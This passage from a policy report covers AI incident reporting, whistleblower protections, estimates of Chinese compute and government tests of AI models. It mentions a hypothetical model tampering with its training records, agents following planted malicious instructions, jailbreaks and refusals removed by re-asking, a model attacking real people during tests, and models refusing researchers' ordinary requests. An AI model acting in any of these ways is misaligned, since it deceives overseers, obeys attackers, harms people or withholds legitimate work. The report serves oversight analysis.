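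AI developers could copy aviation reporting's neutral recipient and feedback, but anonymity would be much harder to provide. Tens of thousands of pilots fly similar aircraft, so removing the name from a report usually hides who wrote it. An unsigned report that an unreleased model had tampered with its training records in October might still be traceable to a single team of eight people.

The immunity does not transfer well either. Pilots fear losing their licence, and the FAA can promise not to take it away. AI engineers have no licence and are more likely to fear their employer, who is not bound by a regulator's promise. For a company, immunity could excuse a deliberate decision to save money on a dangerous test. A safer rule would keep promptly filed reports out of evidence but leave the company liable, as in the protection suggested earlier for voluntary disclosures.

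In aviation, compulsory accident investigations examine flight recorders and wreckage, so confidential reports only have to fill the gaps. In AI, the company usually holds the only record of an incident.

### What stops staff from speaking

Staff can know things that appear in no report, because they see an event before anyone has decided how to classify it. At OpenAI, one team's observation in May did not reach the leaders handling the July outage, so even an honest report by those leaders would have omitted it. Staff also know about tests the company chose not to run and warnings a manager overruled.

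Non-disclosure terms forbid staff to reveal confidential information, while non-disparagement terms forbid them to criticise the company, even using public facts. In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign agreements containing both. The terms had no end date, and staff could not mention that the agreements existed. Those who refused to sign risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who refused, said the shares had made up about 85% of his family's net worth.

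Sam Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares and that he had not known about the clause. The company then released most former staff from the non-disparagement terms. In July 2024, whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, that other OpenAI agreements required staff to get permission before giving information to federal authorities. OpenAI said its policies protected employees' right to make such disclosures.

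Staff may also fear being fired for raising concerns. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI fired in April 2024, said the company had earlier reprimanded him for sending the board a memo about weak security. OpenAI said that raising concerns had not led to his departure. Outsiders cannot easily settle such disputes, and colleagues who see them may keep quiet.

American law often protects only people who report illegal acts. The Defend Trade Secrets Act, for example, lets an employee give trade secrets to an official in confidence, but only to report a suspected violation of law. But much of what worries AI researchers is legal. Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind made this point in a June 2024 open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, and asked companies to provide an anonymous channel to the board, regulators and an independent expert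 body.

### Laws that protect whistleblowers

| | Who has protection | What they can report | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (US) | Employees and contractors | Violations of federal law; security gaps that could let someone steal AI technology; failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger | Bill introduced in May 2025 |
| SB 53 (California) | Employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | Specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk; violations of SB 53 | In force since January 2026 |
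| Labor Law, section 740 (New York) | Current and former employees and many contractors | Suspected violations of law; substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | In force |
| Whistleblower Directive (EU) | Current and former staff, contractors and job applicants | Breaches of the AI Act | Has covered the AI Act since August 2026 |

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the federal bill with support from both parties, and Representatives Jay Obernolte and Ted Lieu introduced a House version. The bill would protect employees who report dangers, even if no law has been broken, and employment contracts could not waive its protections. An employee who suffered retaliation could get the job back with double the lost pay. Both versions went to committee, and neither appears to have become law. If the bill hasn't passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors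 will have to reintroduce it.

California's AI law also protects staff who report dangerous but legal conduct, and it requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. But the law protects few people. It may not cover contractors, or engineers who build training software and happen to find a problem. New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, but the state's general employment law protects more people than California's AI law does.

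The EU protects a wide range of people, but only when they report breaches of the law. An engineer in Paris who reports a frightening but lawful experiment may therefore have less protection than one in New York. Since November 2025, the AI Office has run an encrypted reporting tool that lets officials ask anonymous informants questions.

### Excess, silence and false reports

If the law requires companies to report too many kinds of incidents, officials will receive more reports than they can handle. OpenAI's retrospective review covered billions of agent runs. If one run in a million produced something reportable, every billion runs would generate 1,000 reports, or about four each working day for a year. A sensible rule would require immediate reports only for events that affect outsiders or defeat a major safeguard. Companies could report the rest as quarterly counts, with a few examples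 that officials choose at random.

Under-reporting is the more serious problem, because officials may never notice it. Legislators could require an executive to sign a quarterly statement of the number of incidents, even if it is zero, and make a false zero an offence. Officials could compare the statement with reports from victims and staff. In the Hugging Face case, the victim announced the incident five days before OpenAI did, so victims may sometimes be the faster source. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* shows that, without routine reporting, fifteen states had to act together to demand information after the event.

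A competitor or someone with a grudge could send a false report. The EU Whistleblower Directive protects people who had reasonable grounds to believe what they reported, and requires penalties for those who knowingly lie. Officials should keep an accusation confidential until they have checked it and heard from the company, unless people are in immediate danger. An anonymous tip can justify requesting logs, but is weak grounds for stopping a product.

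Governments still need a way to keep genuine warnings from getting lost among junk messages. OpenAI's notice to Services Australia waited in an inbox that anyone could write to. Governments could give each frontier developer a separate line to an officer on duty, with a way to confirm who is calling, and both sides could test it monthly with a harmless message.

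## Tracking developers that do not cooperate

The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Moonshot AI have no duty to report to the British or American government, and a secretive domestic start-up may ignore its duty to do so. Officials can still learn a good deal about such companies from what they release, buy and build, though some of this evidence is much more reliable than the rest.

| Evidence | What officials can learn | How firm it is |
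|---|---|---|
| Released models | What the model can do | Very firm if they can download it, but covers nothing the developer keeps back |
| Papers and company statements | Training methods, model size, chips used | Moderate: the developer chooses what to include, but outsiders can check some figures |
| Chip sales and customs records | How much computing power a country or company could have | Firm for legal sales, because few factories make the chips; omits smuggling |
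| Power use and building permits | The size of a data centre and when it will open | Firm where permits are public, as in much of the United States |
| Satellite images | Location, construction progress, cooling equipment | Firm on what is standing, moderate on power, weak on who uses it |
| Cloud customer records | Who rents chips, how many and for how long | Firm if the provider knows its real customer, but governments rarely have them |
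| Hiring | New lines of research, possible secret projects | Weak |
| Secret intelligence | Plans, unreleased models, actual use of chips | Anything from firm to false, depending on the source |

Public records are especially thin in China. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) notes that published estimates of the country's data centre capacity differ 15-fold. The largest tenant does not file the annual report that American stock market rules require, and several of the largest landlords have never listed their shares.

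Hiring is weak evidence of a secret programme, but it is hard to hide. *The Closing Window* points out that relatively few researchers can advance the frontier, so a government would struggle to recruit the best of them without anyone noticing. If a dozen well-known scientists stop publishing in the same month, an analyst has reason to look more closely, though the scientists may only have joined a company that does not publish its research.

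### Estimating the capacity of Huawei's Horinger site

Huawei, China's largest designer of AI chips, has a data centre campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, estimated the campus's computing capacity for Epoch AI without the company's help. They started with features visible from space and added an assumption at almost every step.

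1. **Find the AI buildings.** The campus has three zones of nearly identical three-storey buildings. Those in the North zone have few cooling towers. Modern AI servers tend to be more than ten times as power-dense as the industry average, so Cottier and Bye excluded that zone. Four finished buildings with dense cooling remained.
2. **Convert cooling into power.** Almost all the electricity that a chip uses turns into heat. Epoch AI fitted a formula to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, which predicts how much heat a unit can remove from features such as the size and number of its fans. For the four buildings, the formula gives 286 megawatts of computing equipment.
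3. **Decide which buildings are running.** One image shows what looks like water vapour above a cooling tower. In others, the fans have coloured "ghosts", which indicate that they were turning. Three buildings appeared to be in use by August 2026.
4. **Allow for empty racks.** Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* multiplies capacity by about 76%, the reported occupancy rate for the surrounding development area. This reduces the 286 megawatts to about 217, of which the three working buildings account for 170.
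5. **Infer the chips.** No image shows the chips themselves. Cottier and Bye assumed that each building holds what Huawei was selling about four months before it opened. This gives about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older 910B chips, or roughly 1,500 watts per chip including its share of the other equipment.
6. **Convert to a common unit.** Huawei's disclosures suggest that a 910C performs like 0.76 of an Nvidia H100, a standard American AI chip. The total comes to about 81,000 H100-equivalents.

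The 90% range around that total is 36,000 to 141,000. Errors in the separate steps multiply. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, real cooling capacity could be half or twice what the formula predicts, although where reference values were available, the predictions fell between 77% and 118% of them. Mistaking the type of equipment can cause larger errors. When Epoch AI applied its cooling tower formula to a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, it got 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. It later learned that the units were air-cooled condensers.

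Sales figures provide a partial check on the estimate. Huawei had sold about 907,000 910C chips by the end of March 2026, so the estimate implies that Horinger holds about 11% of them, which is plausible for one of the country's largest sites.

Officials can compare Horinger with American sites more confidently than they can state its capacity. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world, has about 14 times Horinger's estimated capacity. If the Colossus figure is right, Horinger's range of estimates puts it at between 3% and 12% of Colossus 2's capacity, so an official can safely say that it is far smaller. Concluding from this one site that China's developers have far less computing power would be less safe. Cottier and Bye think two other Chinese sites may match or slightly exceed Horinger, and Epoch AI estimates that its database covers only 46% of the world's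 AI computing capacity, with a range of 30% to 79%.

### What capacity says about training

If every working chip at Horinger spent 90 days on one model, at 40% of its maximum speed, the site could perform about 5 × 10^26 operations. The low and high ends of Epoch AI's range give totals of 2 × 10^26 and 9 × 10^26. An analyst could therefore doubt a report that someone had trained a model there with 10^28 operations in three months.

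But the images do not show that anyone has carried out such a run. The chips would also give off heat if they were used to train twenty smaller models or answer customers' questions. Cottier and Bye think the campus probably serves a mix of users, and Epoch AI warns that outsiders often do not know who rents a site or how much of it they use.

Arithmetic of this kind can also test a company's claims. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines whether the Chinese delivery company Meituan could have trained a one-trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips, as it says it did. If those chips matched the 910C and ran at 40% of their maximum speed, they would perform 2.6 × 10^24 operations a day. Training a model of that size on 15 trillion tokens would take at most 9 × 10^25 operations, or about 35 days, and less if the model used only some of its parameters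 for each token, as many large models do. The chips could therefore have trained the model, but the calculation does not prove that they did.

A developer can also use more computing power than a site holds by renting chips elsewhere. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian article relaying the *South China Morning Post*, puts the foreign computing power that China uses remotely at about one million H100-equivalents this year and forecasts 2.8 million by the end of 2027. This year's figure is about 12 times the estimate for Horinger, and images of China would show none of it.

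### Government tests of Chinese models

Once a Chinese developer releases a model, officials can measure what the model does instead of guessing from the developer's chips. The US testing centre has published several such evaluations under its former name, CAISI. The first, in September 2025, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The best American model solved over 20% more of the software and hacking tasks than the best DeepSeek model. The larger differences were in security. With a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on that DeepSeek model were also 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions planted to divert them from the user's task.

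In spring 2026, CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks. Some of the scores were:

| Test | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking puzzles | 71% | 46% | 32% (partly estimated) |
| Rewriting programs in another language (non-public) | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| Abstract reasoning (mostly non-public) | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| Science questions (public) | 96% | 91% | 90% |
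| University mathematics contest (public) | 96% | 95% | 96% |

DeepSeek's model keeps up on the public mathematics test but falls well behind on tests whose questions it had little chance to see. Familiarity with the public tests may explain part of this pattern. It also arises partly because all three models score close to full marks on those tests, which leaves little room for a better model to stand out.

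To turn the scores into a lag in months, the centre estimated each model's ability and each task's difficulty together, as one might for students and exam questions. V4 Pro came out close to GPT-5, released about eight months earlier. The tests DeepSeek chose had placed it level with American models about two months old. The centre's figure deserves more trust because the centre chose its tests before seeing the results, but any single lag depends on the mix of tasks. For the same model, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found a lag of five months on short hacking tasks and more than seven on a long simulated attack.

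The American evaluations can also be criticised because their publisher has a stake in the results. The 2025 announcement quoted the commerce secretary saying that "American AI dominates", and it reported DeepSeek's political bias and higher cost alongside its security flaws. A foreign ministry might reasonably discount all of it. The 2026 evaluation is more sober, and found that DeepSeek's V4 Pro cost less than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks. However, GPT-5.4 mini was the only American model that met the centre's criteria for the cost comparison. Publishing the tasks would spoil them for testing the next model, so testing by a second government is probably the better safeguard.

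The British and American institutes tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 together in July. They gave it 41 real flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). Kimi K3 never ran code of its choice on the target, while the strongest American models did so in 20 of the 41 cases on average. On The Last Ones, the 32-step network attack described earlier, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and finished once in ten attempts. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation, or training a model on another model's answers, may explain why it was so far behind on exploits.

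### What testers gain from open weights

The institutes tested Kimi K3 before Moonshot published its weights, and the way the model was hosted limited them to a few tests. Its overall hacking score came from a single benchmark, so it was less certain than other models' scores.

CAISI had the weights for DeepSeek V4 Pro and ran the model on rented chips using the developer's recommended settings. It then reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check its setup. Testers who use a company's interface cannot rule out that the company has changed the model overnight, added a hidden filter or recognised the account as a government's. Having the weights assures them that they are testing the same file as everyone else. They can also retrain the model and query it in private, as described earlier, and test the same file again a year later with better tools.

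Nobody can recall copies of open weights, and the refusals trained into them are often easy to remove. UK AISI got past DeepSeek V4 Pro's occasional refusals by asking again.

Open weights show only the minimum a developer can do, because it may have a better model that it has not released. Testers may underestimate even that minimum. UK AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models it tested, and it thinks its results slightly understate their capabilities.

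### Closed models as advance notice

In July, UK AISI found that the best open-weight models matched the hacking skills of closed models released four to seven months earlier. For models released from January to September 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. Methods spread through papers and staff who change jobs, chips improve, and developers can train on the outputs of models they do not own. The skills of today's closed models are therefore a fair forecast of what open-weight models, which anyone can download, will be able to do in a few months.

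Moonshot's next model confirmed this. UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December, reports that the two models did about equally well on three new simulated networks with stronger security. Anthropic's model dates from June, while Moonshot released its model in October and the weights in November. Mythos 5 attacked real people during the British tests in July, and anyone with suitable hardware can now run a model with similar hacking skill without its developer monitoring it.

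GPT-6.2 Astra, which took over the hardened Zero Energy network in every completed run, came out in mid-November. If the gap stays at four to seven months, an open model with that skill would appear between mid-March and mid-June 2027. The gap could widen, since a sharp jump at the frontier may be harder to copy than steady progress. UK AISI cautioned in July that its figures did not predict whether open models would repeat the jumps of that spring. But if a government plans for a four-month gap and the gap turns out to be longer, it will only have repaired its hospital systems earlier than necessary.

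The low price of DeepSeek V4 Pro makes the forecast more pressing. At the developers' advertised rates, one long run on a simulated network cost an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro and about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, though DeepSeek's model made less progress.

### The American rule on remote use

Chinese companies that cannot legally import Nvidia's best chips have been able to rent them abroad. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* said in May that the amount was unknown and that cloud companies, if they tracked it, did not appear to share it with the US government. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that Washington needs something like the identity checks banks run on customers, to enforce its controls and to learn how companies get around them.

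On 19 November 2026, a Commerce Department rule took effect that requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes the rule in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (November 2026). The rule is meant to control access to chips, but the licence applications may be just as useful for monitoring. An ordinary export licence application names the buyer, the end user, the quantity and the intended use. If applications under this rule contain the same details, officials could learn, for example, that a particular Chinese developer wants 40,000 chips in Malaysia from March to August, which would suggest preparation for a large training run. They could also add up the applications by customer and make regular usage reports a condition of each licence.

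They would still miss a lot:

- A customer that rents modest amounts from many providers might never reach a "significant" share at any of them.
- A shell company or reseller can hide who the real user is, especially from a provider that would rather not know.
- Chinese chips in Chinese data centres, such as those at Horinger, need no American licence.
- A provider can usually see how long its chips ran and how much data moved, but not what model the customer trained.
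- A company that breaks the rule will not apply.

Refusing licences can also leave the American government knowing less about Chinese developers. A licensed developer leaves a record of the computing power it uses, but if refused it may turn to smuggled chips or a provider beyond American reach. Whoever decides on the applications should weigh this loss of information, though it is not a decisive reason to approve them, since the computing power itself may matter more.

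### Verification and intelligence collection

In 2026 the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, proposed that the testing centre and industry form a consortium to develop verification technology, equipment that would let one country confirm how another is using its AI chips without seeing the models or data. For example, a sealed device might record enough about a cluster's activity to show an inspector that the cluster had been serving customers rather than training models. The proposal includes shared hardware for experiments, prizes for people who design or defeat such devices, and a purpose-built data centre where every claim about its use can be checked.

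*The Closing Window* explains why trust would be hard to establish. Someone might find a way to fool the monitoring, and even a suspicion of this could make the results worthless to a rival state. The crude fallback is to switch the chips off and let foreign inspectors check that they have no power, but then the chips can't do any useful work. China would also have to agree to host any of these devices on its territory.

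IFP therefore recommends that intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor computing power unilaterally and improve their collection and analysis on foreign AI, and that the Commerce Department track sales of American chips. Unilateral methods might include thermal imaging, measuring electricity demand and intercepting purchase orders. Agencies can also use human sources and break into networks, which may be the only ways to learn that a foreign developer has finished a model and told nobody. But a source inside a company may exaggerate or work for the other side. A careful agency would compare the source's account with evidence from chips, buildings and released models, and report which parts it could not confirm.

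### Efficient training, hidden chips and mirror-imaging

All evidence from hardware becomes weaker as AI methods improve. Epoch AI projects that Horinger will grow from 81,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028, a 1.7-fold increase that satellites should be able to track. If the compute needed for a given capability also falls by three-quarters a year, the rate used earlier, the site's chips will be able to do almost ten times as much by then, mostly because of software improvements that satellites cannot detect.

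Developers can also spread training across several sites, so that no single building looks large enough to train a frontier model. *The Closing Window* suggests asking internet providers to look for the heavy data traffic that such training may produce between sites. But a competent adversary could disguise that traffic, and intelligence agencies might then have to find the operation directly.

Smuggled chips leave no formal record to follow, but they are unlikely to close China's gap with the United States in computing power. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) projects that Huawei will produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much total computing power as Nvidia. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of advanced memory in 2028, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's. However, training one dangerous model requires far less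 computing power than closing the national gap. A hidden cluster of 25,000 smuggled H100s could perform about 2 × 10^26 operations in four months, twice the threshold for most American reporting duties.

Analysts can also misread good evidence by assuming that foreigners will act as they would, a mistake known as mirror-imaging. India's nuclear tests in May 1998 surprised American intelligence, even though it had been monitoring the site by satellite. The engineers had hidden their preparations, often by working at night. A review led by the retired admiral David Jeremiah found that analysts had also expected India's new government to behave as an American one would, although the ruling party had written in its manifesto about acquiring nuclear weapons.

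An analyst of Chinese AI might similarly expect a developer to build one enormous site, put its newest chips there and announce its best model, because American companies tend to. The Horinger estimate depends on the weaker assumption that Huawei filled each building with the chips it was selling at the time. A second team could look at the same images and assume that Huawei keeps its best chips at a site nobody has examined. To rule that out, the original analysts would have to account for the 89% of 910C chips that their estimate does not place at Horinger.

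## Protecting information and sharing it between governments

A government that holds test results, company filings and intelligence about foreign developers has to decide who else may see them. Each additional reader may be able to act on a finding, but might also leak it, have it stolen by a spy or use it against the company that supplied it.

Suppose each reader has an independent 1% chance of leaking a document in a year. With *n* readers, the chance of at least one leak is

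chance of a leak = 1 − 0.99^*n*

This comes to about 10% for 10 readers, 39% for 50 and 87% for 200. The tenth reader adds almost a full percentage point, while the 200th adds only 0.14. A list of 200 is therefore an awkward compromise, because the document will probably leak and most hospitals still won't have seen it. Officials often do better to keep the dangerous details among very few people and write a separate version for everyone else. (Real readers aren't equally careful, and a spy who gets into one email system may reach many of them at once.)

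### Ways to limit access

The simplest protection is a confidentiality agreement between the AI company and the agency that lists who may read the information and what they may use it for. The two can sign one in days, but it may stop officials from acting on a finding that nobody foresaw. For example, testers who have promised to show results only to national security staff need the AI company's permission before they can warn a water utility about a risk they found.

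A promise of confidentiality is worth little if a competitor can get the file through a freedom-of-information request. American law exempts trade secrets and confidential commercial information. Since a 2019 Supreme Court decision, an agency can withhold information that a company keeps private and supplied under a promise of privacy, without showing that release would cause substantial competitive harm. Britain's exemption for commercial interests requires officials to weigh the public interest too. Broad exemptions encourage companies to write frankly, but they make it hard for a journalist to discover that an agency received a warning and ignored it. An agency could help by publishing a log of what it received and when, without the contents.

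Letting people examine model weights and the most sensitive test questions in a secure room, on computers with no outside connection, is safer than sending the information to them. The work is slow, and anyone without clearance, including many foreign experts, has to rely on a summary.

Tiered access gives different people different versions of a system. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 as one model with two levels of safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, while only vetted people and organisations get direct access to Mythos, which is more permissive in biology and cybersecurity. Cyber agencies similarly use the Traffic Light Protocol to grade unclassified warnings from red (named recipients only) to clear (anyone).

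Choosing who belongs in the top tier is difficult. In July, *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) and *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (CNBC, 2026) described how the administration had taken over choices that Anthropic and OpenAI used to make themselves. A White House official told CNBC that the administration did not approve private companies' releases. Whoever chooses must weigh a large bank, whose security team can make good use of early access, against a rural hospital, which needs the help more but has fewer staff to act on it.

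Classification protects information best, because leaking it can be a crime, but it excludes most people who run the systems at risk. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reports that more than 100 companies warned in an open letter in August that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, with hospitals and water plants among the likely targets. Hardly any hospital staff have a security clearance. Some state officials do, but they cannot pass a classified finding to a city water engineer. Members of Congress can see classified material without a clearance, but they cannot discuss it at a public hearing.

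Representative Lori Trahan argued that AI governance belongs in a civilian agency "where it can be seen and questioned" (Nolan, 2026). By then the White House had decided not to publish its testing framework, so allies had to guess how it would work, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Gizmodo had also reported doubts about whether the US testing centre could still publish its findings.

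Intelligence agencies partly solve this problem by writing reports with a "tear line". The text below the line contains what outsiders need but leaves out sources and methods, so agencies can share it separately. For example, an agency could tell a hospital to replace a piece of software by March without mentioning the secret test behind the instruction. But the hospital would have to take the instruction on trust, and might give priority to repairs it knows the reasons for.

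Companies also care what else officials might do with their information. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported in August that technology companies were pitching ideas to keep federal contracts going. If the officials who read a developer's test results also buy its models, the developer has a reason to make those results look good. Aviation dealt with a similar problem by sending pilots' reports to NASA instead of the agency that licenses pilots. A 2002 US law gives companies comparable protection when they volunteer information about weaknesses in critical infrastructure. Agencies can't release the information under freedom-of-information law, and they need consent to use it directly in a civil lawsuit.

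Keeping information within one office is a problem when another office needs it. Testers might discover that a model obeys instructions hidden in documents while the army, which cannot see their results, is signing a contract for it. An exception for serious dangers would solve this, but it has to be narrow and agreed beforehand, or companies will assume that everything they disclose can reach government buyers.

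### The cryptography findings of 2026

The encryption that protects online banking and private messages relies on mathematical problems that computers cannot solve in a useful time. Someone who finds a shortcut may be able to read the messages or forge signatures. Cryptographic findings are unusually difficult to share because a full report of a new way to break a cipher contains the attack. A report that a model broke into a test network, by comparison, does not tell the reader how to break into a real one.

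In July, Anthropic published its first results openly. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers, and another on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither attack affected any system in use, so publication helped other researchers at little risk.

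*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google privately told the NSA and the US testing centre that they were making much faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help to unlock encryption. These conversations began in the summer. The companies had not broken encryption, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power.

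On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed part of this in a joint statement. While testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had promptly told the government and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They said the findings posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the post-quantum standards, newer methods that rely on different mathematics. They had restricted access to the findings, would not publish their methods or exact dates of discovery, and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping develop new attacks, but they announced no pause in research.

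The evidence for a pause in cryptography research comes from unnamed sources. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) relays a *New York Times* report that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to stop and to confine further work to a small team that coordinates with the agency. A Reuters report, carried in Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), added that Google had also paused at the agency's request. It said the NSA was considering security clearances for sensitive work, limits on what commercial users could do, and a requirement that the agency see significant findings first.

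Several news organisations have reported that the NSA asked companies for a pause, but they may have spoken to some of the same people. *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026) reports that the agency pushed back on these accounts on 8 December. OpenAI's Sam Altman said on a podcast that the government was right to decide "who sees what when" in this field. It is therefore likely, but not established, that the NSA made the request, and VandeHei found it unclear whether every company complied.

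The partial secrecy confused people who had to respond. On 2 December, the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information", as quoted in The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). The same day, the NSA and two other federal bodies said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Both statements could be true of a serious flaw that takes a long time to exploit, but outsiders lacked the details to check them. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay report in *The world is not ending* (2026) that even cybersecurity experts struggled to judge the danger and that the price of bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, plunged.

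Even so, the government could tell defenders to move to post-quantum cryptography, the most important step, without telling attackers how the old methods fail. But the companies named no affected algorithm, so a hospital that uses several kinds of encryption does not know which to replace first. Waiting is also risky, because a spy can record encrypted messages today and read them once a practical attack exists. Anthropic and OpenAI brought forward their own moves by several years and still expect to need until the first half of 2027.

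### Whether to slow the research

Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer who won the Turing Award, accepts secrecy about specific attacks but opposes slowing the research. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, welcomes closer work between AI companies, security agencies and cryptographers, and thinks careful disclosure essential when defenders need time to make repairs. But people trust a cipher because many experts have tried to break it and failed. She also argues that nobody can assume a mathematical discovery will stay inside one country or a few companies, so a pause in America would not stop an adversary from finding the same thing. (She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, as the article discloses.)

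History only partly supports her argument. In 1974, researchers at IBM discovered a powerful method of attacking ciphers, now called differential cryptanalysis, and kept it secret after discussions with the NSA. The method stayed secret until academic cryptographers published it in about 1990, but in the meantime designers elsewhere created ciphers that it could break.

A secret like this would probably not last as long now. One of Reuters' sources said that the pause had delayed Anthropic by nearly two months and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. If both figures are right, a complete pause would already have used up about two-thirds of the lead.

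The best argument for a pause is the risk of theft. According to VandeHei, some intelligence officials feared that China could steal the companies' work, in which case it would learn from American research about an attack it had not yet found itself. Better security at the companies would reduce that risk without stopping the work. Anthropic says it tests its models' cryptographic skill before release to learn what they can do. If a pause stopped those tests, officials would know less about the next model.

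Academic researchers may lose access too. Grubbs (2026), in *Un cri de cœur chiffré*, considers the safety concerns legitimate but says that models have begun to refuse colleagues' ordinary research requests, including some the models would have helped with weeks earlier. Sources told Reuters that foreign cryptographers might be barred from seeing their own work if the US government classified it.

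Giving the government a first look at significant findings does the least damage of the reported proposals, because research can continue and the government learns more. But the NSA should not be the only agency to get that first look. It breaks foreign communications as well as protecting American ones, so it sometimes benefits when a flaw stays unrepaired. The civilian testing centre has no such interest and could press for a warning if it received each finding on the same day as the NSA.

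### The American request to test first

On 1 September, Anthropic announced Mythos 5.1 without first giving UK AISI access to it. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, notes that Anthropic had never before left the institute out of pre-release model tests.

The likely reason is that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the British institute until the US government had tested them, which Politico's Sophia Cai and Joseph Bambridge reported on 24 September. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). A senior American official told Politico that this had been the policy for every new frontier model, "because they're American companies". The aim was to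 secure American systems before partners saw the models, as Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) also reported.

A government may reasonably want to repair its own systems first, and each additional tester increases the risk of a leak. But criminals may attack countries whose governments have not yet received the model. The delay also deprived the Americans of a second opinion from a well-funded institute with its own simulated networks.

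On 11 October the *Telegraph* reported that the administration had reversed the decision. The White House and the two companies did not immediately comment when Reuters asked (The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, 2026). UK AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its release in November, which is consistent with a reversal. British access is still insecure because it depends on companies' consent, and an informal request from Washington was apparently enough to interrupt it.

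### Agreements between governments

In April 2024 the British and American institutes signed a memorandum of understanding on joint testing and staff exchanges. Later that year they jointly tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release, and in July 2026 they tested Moonshot's Kimi K3. The memorandum created no legal right to see a model, so it could not protect Britain in September.

A wider network of institutes, which began in November 2024 with ten members including Japan, Kenya, Singapore and the European Union, has mainly compared testing methods. Its first joint exercise used Meta's Llama 3.1, an open-weight model, so members could take part without sharing confidential information. This is a good way to learn how to test, but governments learn little from it about models that companies have not yet released.

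Intelligence allies can share more, but the recipient usually needs the originator's permission to pass anything on. Britain might learn from the United States of a danger to British hospitals and need American permission to warn them. A jointly approved public statement avoids this problem but contains less detail. The Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, issued one in June 2026. It warned that serious AI-enabled attacks were months away rather than years, but named no AI company, according to NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*.

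Britain now wants a broader agreement. In October, Butcher (2026) reported in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* that the government was preparing to call for international regulation. The UK Prime Minister's Office then set out plans for a "Manchester Compact" in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (November 2026). Britain will seek the compact during its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies. It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

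"Independent checks" could mean anything from hiring an auditor to letting foreign institutes test models before release, and only the latter would have helped Britain in September. The G20 also includes China and Russia. Including them would make a shared incident form more valuable, since an escaped agent can cross any border, but the United States is unlikely to send them details of a new cyberattack. A compact this broad is better suited to common definitions and emergency contacts, with smaller groups sharing the sensitive results.

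### Countries without a frontier developer

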